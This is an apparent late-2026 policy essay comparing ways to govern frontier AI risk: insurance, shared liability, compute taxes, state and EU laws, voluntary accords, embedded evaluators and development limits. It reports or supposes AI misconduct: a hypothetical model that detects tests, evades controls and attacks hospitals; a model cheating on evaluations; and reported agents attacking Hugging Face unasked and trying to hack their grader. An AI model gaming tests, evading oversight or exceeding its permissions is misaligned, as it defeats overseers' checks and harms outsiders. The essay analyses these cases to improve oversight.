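But insurers became less willing to cover AI during 2026. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that they appeared to be preparing to exclude it. In September, most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and property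 damage, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover faulty professional work, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Insurance covered catastrophes even less. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) found that existing policies probably covered most small AI accidents, such as false answers and copyright violations, but almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. According to Trout, a company can get at most about $20 billion of cover, usually spread over several policies.

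*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A $10 trillion harm would be more than 6,000 times larger. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) argues that the US government should help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will use more AI. Cheaper insurance for ordinary accidents could increase AI use without making a catastrophe less likely.

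### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for dangerous work, making the company pay part of each loss, or refusing cover. Trout asks when the benefits of these measures outweigh the harm from moral hazard.

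Insurance can make a developer safer only if something is already making the developer too careless, such as competition, overconfidence or an inability to pay, and the insurer can correct it. This is most likely for large accidents that hurt people who aren't customers, since customers can demand ordinary safety themselves. Insurance also works better when there are few developers to inspect, liability is strict, and there is only one specialised insurer. When insurers compete, one can pay to make a developer safer and then lose that developer to a cheaper rival.

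Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company didn't fund the research. Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay $20 billion themselves, which goes against the usual case for compulsory insurance. In mid-2025, smaller developers probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money. Anthropic's value has since grown from about $60 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion, so it could now probably pay too. But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that anyone can insure, so the finding doesn't show whether a company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

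Trout concludes that insurance could still counter the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and the neglect of shared safety research, but only under a carefully designed law. The law would require the few leading developers to buy at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, with no exclusions for the worst threats. They couldn't use a captive insurer, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer. If they didn't, it would make the insurance industry create a pool.

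Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout for smaller policies. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, less than 1 percent of what Anthropic was spending on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. A premium that low won't slow developers down, so most of the benefit would have to come from the conditions insurers attach to coverage.

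The insurer has a limited incentive to set strict requirements. With a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, its expected loss on a $2 billion policy is only $2 million a year. The developer in the earlier example already has $1 billion at stake. The insurer would care much more about a 5 percent yearly chance of a $2 billion accident, which would cost it an average of $100 million a year. Trout expects that preventing those accidents would also make worse ones less likely. Like Weil's similar assumption about near misses, this fails for a model that behaves well until it can do great damage.

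### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other developers should jointly pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky that developer was. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and expects it to make developers watch one another.

Suppose five developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. Under ordinary liability, each expects to lose $1 billion from a catastrophe of its own and nothing from its rivals'. Under shared liability, any of the five catastrophes would bankrupt them all, so each also expects to lose $4 billion from catastrophes its rivals cause. Each developer has the same incentive to be careful as before, but now also has a strong incentive to make its rivals careful.

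But each developer would prefer somebody else to do the policing. A $1 billion programme that halved one developer's risk would save each of the five developers $500 million. Together they would gain $2.5 billion, yet none would pay for the programme alone. They would need an agreement, and Friedman suggests explicitly exempting it from antitrust law. They would also have to show their most valuable research to inspectors from rival companies, or to someone those companies trust.

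Shared losses alone may not be enough to stop developers from racing. In Gan's model, three developers race even though a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy all three. They can't inspect one another or make agreements, so the value of Friedman's proposal depends on whether the law would make real developers do these things.

Moral hazard becomes a problem if rivals start sharing the bill before the responsible developer has run out of money. A $1 trillion developer could pay for a $500 billion accident itself. If rivals covered everything above $100 billion, the developer would have only a fifth as much reason to prevent the accident. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only once the responsible developer is bankrupt. But bankruptcy might scatter the developer's safety researchers or hand its models to a more reckless buyer. Friedman also considers lending the developer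 the money and making it repay its rivals over time.

The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive. Friedman suggests basing each developer's share on computing power, model size and revenue. A developer could then lower its share by becoming smaller, but not by testing its models more thoroughly.

The nearest precedent is the guaranty funds that American states use for insurance companies. When an insurer fails, the others contribute to a fund that pays its customers. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, tested whether these funds led insurers to monitor one another or to take more risk at one another's expense. They found that insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states introduced the funds. This supports the worry about free-riding, although the funds mostly charged insurers by their volume of business, and charging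 by riskiness might have worked better.

### Nuclear reactors

The nuclear industry combines insurance with shared liability. Private companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each plant must now carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must pay up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide whether to help the remaining victims.

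Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators have never had to use the shared layer. The system has therefore been tested only by a small accident. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit.

Its record on prevention is better. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers less safe. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The leading government estimate was once in 20,000 years, and later accident data were closer to the insurers' estimate.

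Operators also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff to inspect other companies' plants. They founded it in 1979, after Three Mile Island and four years after Congress created the shared layer, so they were probably motivated more by fear that another accident would close the whole industry than by the prospect of sharing its costs. AI developers might similarly wait for a serious accident before they let rivals inspect them.

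An AI insurer would have a harder job than a nuclear insurer, because reactor designs change slowly and engineers understand many of the steps that lead to a meltdown. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one could fail in a way that nobody has seen. Trout's case histories suggest that insurers can price dangers they recognise but miss those they haven't imagined. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, for example, insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge.

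### Bonds for mines and wells

US law requires coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start mining. Many buy a bond, which obliges another company to pay if they don't do the work. Regulators also let some large companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay on the basis of their financial strength, without setting money aside. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. Real guarantees later replaced most of the promises, but the bankruptcies showed that a coal company's financial strength can disappear before it has restored the land.

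The same could happen to a frontier developer. Its $1 trillion value rests mostly on expected future profits, and a disaster that led governments to ban its models would destroy much of that value before victims could collect damages.

Real guarantees have worked better. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to obtain bonds. Some small producers with poor environmental records left the business, and pollution fell among the producers affected. Bonds therefore seem useful against small developers that might cause serious harm and then close.

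A mine's damage is nearly certain, engineers can estimate the cost of repairing it, and an inspector can see when the work is finished. None of this is true of an AI catastrophe. A bond would suit AI better if a developer lost it for breaking a safety rule, such as using a model internally before outside testers approved it. The regulator could then collect before a disaster happened. Unless it forfeited the bond, the developer would pay only the difference between its cost of capital and the interest on the deposit. If its capital costs 10 percent a year and a $10 billion deposit earns 4 percent, that difference is $600 million a year.

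### Taxing and subsidising computing power

A tax can also collect money before a catastrophe. Weil supports carbon taxes but doubts that the same approach would work for AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, so a government can tax emissions by the tonne. Two models trained with the same computing power may pose very different risks, so a tax on chips would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. If a government could measure each model's risk well enough to tax it accurately, it could also forbid the dangerous ones.

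A tax on chips might still reduce risk by making the race more expensive, but it would also make safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study which effect is larger. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, while safety work improves the odds that it avoids a disaster:

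performance = B × (performance computing power)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety computing power)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and α and β measure how quickly its returns shrink. The most important number, θ, measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. For identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

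Suppose both kinds of work have square-root returns, so α/β is 1, and a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Cheaper chips then let the developer double the computing power it uses for each. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 86 percent, and a tax that prevented the expansion would help. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 91 percent, and the tax would do harm. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, but it may rise as the models become better at hiding what they do, which would strengthen the case for a tax.

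Giving one developer extremely cheap chips can make disaster very unlikely in this model, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But a modest subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. This can happen even when the subsidy goes to a developer that is somewhat more careful than its rivals, because they may cut corners to keep up. Helping a much more careful developer is reliably better than helping its rival only if the winner alone can cause a disaster. That condition doesn't hold if, as Gan assumes, any frontier developer could cause a catastrophe during the race.

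Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many values but didn't prove them in general. The case for the very large subsidy also assumes that developers care only about winning. A developer that would profit from better models even without rivals might use its cheap chips to make its models more capable.

All these subsidies are flawed because a developer can use the chips for anything. A government could instead pay only for safety work, but in Tsoy's model of ordinary accidents, even this can fail if others respond by doing less. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a developer cheaper computing power in return for a promised level of safety. Such a contract would resemble a spending floor with the public paying part of the cost, and the government would have the same difficulty deciding what counted as safety.

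## Laws and supervisors that require safety work

Liability and taxes give developers a reason to make their models safer but let them decide how. A government can also require the safety work itself. Restaurant rules illustrate four ways to do this. A restaurant may have to publish its hygiene plan (a duty to disclose), check its fridges twice a day (a duty to follow a process), or serve food that doesn't make anyone ill (a duty to reach a result). It may also need an inspector's approval before it opens, just as an AI developer would need permission before releasing a model under this kind of rule.

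Officials can enforce a duty to disclose without knowing much about AI. They need to know more to choose the right safety checks, and if developers need permission to release a system, officials have to judge it before the public has used it. In December 2026, American state laws on frontier AI mostly required disclosure, while Anthropic's chief executive was asking for much stricter rules.

### California's SB 53

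SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations on a chip) to train. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, protect their models from theft and use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Its threshold for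 catastrophic risk is far below civilisation-scale harm, covering any risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, but it also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Each developer writes its own framework, so it can limit its obligations by promising less. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

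California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic brings in that much in about 11 minutes at its second-quarter rate of revenue. A six-week delay would cost the company roughly $60 billion on the assumptions of Gan's racing model, so a fine this small will not persuade a developer to hold back a model. The law is more useful for helping outsiders learn about developers, since it also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

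### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stronger law in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording close to California's SB 53. The amended act drops the prohibition and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a stricter deadline than SB 53's, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

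The prohibition was vague, and a developer could fairly have complained that nobody knew how much risk was unreasonable. But it was the only part of the act that a developer could break even if it had followed all of its own procedures.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must test them, protect them from theft, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents.

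The duties are broad, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 offers developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter decide in advance how much risk they will accept from weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They then test each model against those limits, usually with independent evaluators as well, and send the Commission's AI Office a report before selling it. If the risk exceeds their limits, they must not go ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

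The act mostly requires developers to follow procedures. It also requires them to reduce risk, which is closer to requiring a result, but developers who sign the code set their own limit on acceptable risk. The AI Office receives their reports but doesn't have to approve them, so developers don't need permission to release a model.

Developers have more to lose under this law than under the American ones. The largest fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $1.4 billion, only about 2 percent of the cost of the six-week delay. The Commission's power to examine a model and order it off the European market is a stronger threat, although a model that a developer never sells may fall outside the act.

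### Congress and state law

In December 2026 no federal law required American developers to do safety work or overrode (pre-empted) the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal them, and the states kept legislating (Parekh 2026, *AI*, a newsletter post). Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in 2026.

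In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models. According to CGTN (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, welcomed it but wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Three years is twice as long as the whole race in Gan's main scenario, so even temporary preemption could outlast the period in which state laws would matter most.

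The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July. It would require frontier developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also replace state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE with a national standard.

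House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Federal legislation was still largely stalled at the end of November (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and many want AI legislation, but Trump could veto it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, although a federal standard is now possible.

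### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The text fits on one page and describes four layers of control:

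1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Its controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

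The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it might eventually be sensible to turn the four layers into legal requirements, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Until then, a company that ignores the accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility.

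Under the accord, companies promise to be audited. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer could give safety 1 percent of its research computing power, release a stronger model every month, and still pass all four layers if its monitoring works as designed. The accord sets no minimum on resources for safety and no limit on how often companies release stronger models.

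The fourth layer could still help. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should also reach independent directors. But none of the layers sends the findings to a government or the public, so outsiders might never learn if the directors ignored them too.

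### Testing models like aircraft

Amodei used to ask governments mainly for disclosure laws. He argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form those dangers would take, and that disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived, above all in the hacking ability of an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos Preview.

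In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified outside tester would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

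In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the June proposals, but it was much weaker than those proposals. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

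The department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would defer to neither the department nor the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but one critic noted that the draft didn't tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. The draft would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

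Hashim says the draft has good provisions on security and automated AI research, and attributes its limits on government to Anthropic's fear of an administration that had already targeted it. This fear is reasonable, but a court could protect the company more safely. For example, the government could block a model immediately, with the order lapsing after 30 days unless a court confirmed it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the wording on state laws, which he called "not precise enough". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported the planned revision.

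Amodei returned to the subject in the essay of 30 November that set out his principles for legislation. Parekh's account of it shows how far it had moved from the draft:

| | June essay | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models? | An agency or authorised private bodies | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies or licensed private bodies |
| Who can block a model? | The government | A federal court, at the government's request | The government, through a defined process |
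| What can they block? | Release | Release or use | Release or an internal training run |

Developers would also have to assess the risk of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, since a model can be stolen or go wrong before it is released. Parekh compares the combined rules to a licence to train. A federal law would mainly set minimum requirements, so states could go further in most areas, and complying with it wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits. The same essay proposes limits on the speed of AI development. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

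### Evaluators inside the company

A tester who receives a finished model can miss problems that were visible during its training. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training process. Anthropic promised in September to admit such evaluators and had begun working with them by November.

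Amodei's example is METR, which had several weeks to test GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. METR's researchers could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered their questions about how it had trained the model. They couldn't watch the training, and OpenAI had to approve their report before publication. An embedded evaluator could see that a model had cheated on tests halfway through training and that the developer had then rewarded it for cheating less visibly, while a tester who arrived a month before release might see only a model that no longer appeared to cheat.

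Amodei compares this arrangement to banking, where regulators place supervisors in the largest banks. But bank examiners have much more power:

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Why do they have access? | The company agreed to it | The law requires it |
| Who chooses them? | The company | The regulator |
| What can they see? | Safety practices, incidents and training | Nearly all of the bank's business |
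| What happens if they find a problem? | They can report it | The regulator can order changes, fine the bank or remove its managers |

Even the examiners' powers may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Some of the warnings about its access to cash dated from late 2021, about 16 months earlier. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses and were too slow to make it fix the ones they found. The government could still rescue the bank's depositors. In Gan's main scenario, the race lasts 18 months, so a supervisor who waited 16 months would act when it was almost over.

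Embedded evaluators need a deadline after which somebody must act on their findings. For example, a law could require a developer to stop using a model internally if it had not resolved a serious finding within two weeks. The evaluators would also need the right to report findings to the regulator without the developer's approval.

### Letting the industry write the rules

A supervisor may struggle to keep its rules up to date when models change every few months. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes that developers write the rules and a government agency approve them. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, takes the idea from FINRA, the private regulator that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

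FINRA writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or ban them from the business. The SEC must approve major rule changes, which often takes a few months after the public has commented. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. Brokers' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. Brokers must belong to FINRA, so they can't escape a rule by leaving.

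Under Thomas's proposal for AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join a self-regulator. The self-regulator would be built from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that most large developers had joined by April 2026. Each company would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors. Its rules could set minimum testing periods or even require developers to spend a minimum share of revenue on safety. If a model scored above a danger threshold for biological weapons, the developer would have to run more tests and submit the results before release, and poor results could block the release. If the developer released the model anyway, the self-regulator could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could go to court if the self-regulator did nothing.

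The signatories of the White House Accord also promised to meet and agree on standards, but no agency approves those standards, and a company can leave when they become expensive. Compulsory membership binds every American competitor to the rules. It also addresses an antitrust problem, because rivals who privately agree to slow down may violate the law, while Congress can permit them to set joint safety rules under an agency's supervision.

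Funding a self-regulator would cost large developers little. If 12 members equally split a budget of $120 million a year, each would pay $10 million. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing power about every four hours.

### A developer that follows every procedure

Suppose a developer publishes a safety framework, runs every test in it, and hires an outside auditor, who confirms that it ran them all. The model passes because it can tell when someone is testing it. A month after release, it gets around its controls and disables computers at hundreds of hospitals, killing 60 people and causing $2 billion in damage.

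| Law or proposal | Main kind of duty | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Disclosure | The developer reports the incident and pays no fine under either law |
| The RAISE Act as first passed | Result | The developer pays a fine if a court finds that the risk was unreasonable |
| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure and process | The developer passes its audit, then reports the incident |
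| EU AI Act | Process | The Commission can order the model off the market |
| White House Accord | Process, but voluntary | The developer pays no penalty |
| Amodei's June proposal | Permission before release | The government can reverse the release, but may have allowed it |
| Supervised self-regulation | Process, with permission for the riskiest models | The self-regulator can quickly change the tests for every developer |

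None of these would have been certain to stop the model. Requiring permission before release has the best chance, but it depends on how well the tests work. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and the tests catch 8 of those 10 while wrongly failing 5 percent of the safe ones. About 2 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, down from 10 percent before testing. If dangerous models learn to recognise tests and only 4 of the 10 are caught, almost 7 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, but the developers' paperwork would look the same.

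The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had not fully explained to the FAA how the flight-control software behind the crashes worked, and its own employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane had complied with the rules. Congressional investigators took that as evidence that the rules were defective, since two compliant planes had crashed.

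Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months while Boeing fixed it. They could respond to the hospital attack the same way if they could recall every copy of the model. They could not recall a model whose weights were public, or one that had copied itself elsewhere.

A law can make this failure less likely by letting the supervisor refuse a model that has passed every test. Evidence from embedded evaluators would be especially useful, because they might have seen the model behave differently when it appeared to be unobserved. A supervisor with this much discretion can also favour some companies, so Amodei wants a defined process and limits the June proposal to four named risks. A sensible compromise is to make the supervisor publish its reasons, with secrets removed, and to let a court overturn a refusal later. A mistaken refusal would then cost the developer some weeks of sales, which is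 a much smaller loss than the hospitals' patients would avoid if the refusal were correct.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies can weaken a supervisor by controlling its income, its staff or its information, a problem known as regulatory capture. Anthropic's October draft would have let developers pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. But a developer might not rehire an evaluator that failed it the year before. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point", as Hashim reported.

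Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy on a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

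Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and the regulator could choose who inspects each developer. Random assignment would be harder here because few organisations are qualified to inspect a frontier developer, and rechecking an alignment assessment is much harder than measuring smoke. But having the regulator choose would at least stop developers from picking the most lenient inspector.

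Industry influence is a more obvious danger when companies write the rules. FINRA's predecessor, for example, failed to stop Nasdaq dealers from avoiding certain price quotes, a practice that kept their profit margins wide. Academics exposed the practice in 1994, and the SEC then required more independent board members. A self-regulator for AI would have perhaps a dozen members, each very influential. If each had a board seat, an independent majority would require at least 13 other directors. Thomas replies that a small group is also easier to watch, and that companies already influence AI policy through lobbying that the public can't see.

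Gan's racing model suggests that an industry regulator might be stricter on some risks than its critics expect. The model's three developers would gain from a common rule, because a catastrophe at any of them would destroy them all. They would have much less reason to agree on costly rules against the hospital attack, whose victims are outsiders. So the supervising agency should watch most closely for harms that the companies could survive.

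### Finding people who can judge a model

The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them, and governments can't match their pay. A self-regulator funded by fees could pay market salaries. Thomas suggests that developers could also lend it safety researchers to help write the tests, but researchers who expect to return to their employer may hesitate to make that company's work harder. Barring them from working on their own company's models would remove the most direct conflict of interest.

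Embedded evaluators are another answer, because they learn how a developer works by being there every day. Over time, though, they may come to trust their hosts too much. The US regulator of national banks deals with this by regularly moving its lead examiners to other banks. An AI supervisor could do the same, but each evaluator would then arrive at a rival developer knowing the previous one's secrets.

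### The burden on new developers

Safety rules can protect established companies by making it expensive to compete with them. Thomas answers that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would hardly matter. Newcomers could also object to unfair rules before the agency approved them. This answer is convincing for fees of $10 million a year, but less so for a long testing period, because an established developer can keep selling its older models while it waits and a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

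Fewer competitors might also be safer, as in Gan's racing model. But companies that would profit from keeping rivals out should not be the ones to decide whether to limit competition.

California exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its rules. This protects small companies, but it would also exempt a new developer that raised billions of dollars, sold nothing and trained a model as dangerous as any of its rivals'. The EU's threshold is based on computing power, so it would cover that developer once the model was on the European market. A law could combine the two approaches by applying the same safety tests to every model above a threshold of computing power and charging each developer for the tests in proportion to its revenue.

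## Limits on how fast AI capability may advance

Safety tests apply to one model at a time, so a developer that passes every test can still build stronger models faster than anyone learns to control them. In December 2026, no American or European law limited that speed. Amodei had called for such a limit in September. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for such a limit.

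### Four kinds of limit

A pause stops progress in AI capability for a while, and a speed limit lets it continue more slowly. A waiting period lets developers build a stronger model but makes them wait a set time before using it. A cap forbids models above a certain level of capability until developers meet a condition, such as better monitoring.

| Limit | Example | Best model in use after six months | After a year |
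|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Level 16 | Level 22 |
| Pause | No progress for six months | Level 10 | Level 16 |
| Speed limit | Half the normal pace | Level 13 | Level 16 |
| Waiting period | Two months before anyone uses a new model | Level 14 | Level 20 |
| Cap | Nothing above level 12 until monitoring improves | Level 12 | Level 12, unless monitoring has improved |

The pause and the speed limit lead to the same capability level after a year, but the pause gives researchers six months with a single model. The waiting period in the table never slows research, on the assumption that developers don't need the newest model to build the next one. If they do need it, each wait also delays the following model. A cap has no end date, so how long it lasts depends on who decides whether developers have met the condition.

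### Why Amodei wants to slow down

The general argument for pacing, as Amodei calls it, has four premises:

1. AI capability is growing faster than knowledge of how to control it.
2. That knowledge keeps growing when capability stands still or grows slowly.
3. Developers will use the extra time for safety work.
4. Rivals will slow down too, or won't be able to catch up in the time gained.
5. So slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely.

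Amodei bases the first premise on two developments. One is that AI has advanced much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group also tried to hack the program grading its work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The attack is good evidence that developers can't yet rely on their agents' aims, but the 6-to-12-month estimate is Amodei's own judgment.

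The second premise was weaker when campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023. Amodei thought then that extra time would be of little use, because models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to learn how to prevent either. Current models can do both, so researchers can now study these problems directly, and Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) similarly assumes, in its scenario, that a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of computing power makes every later model 64 percent less dangerous.

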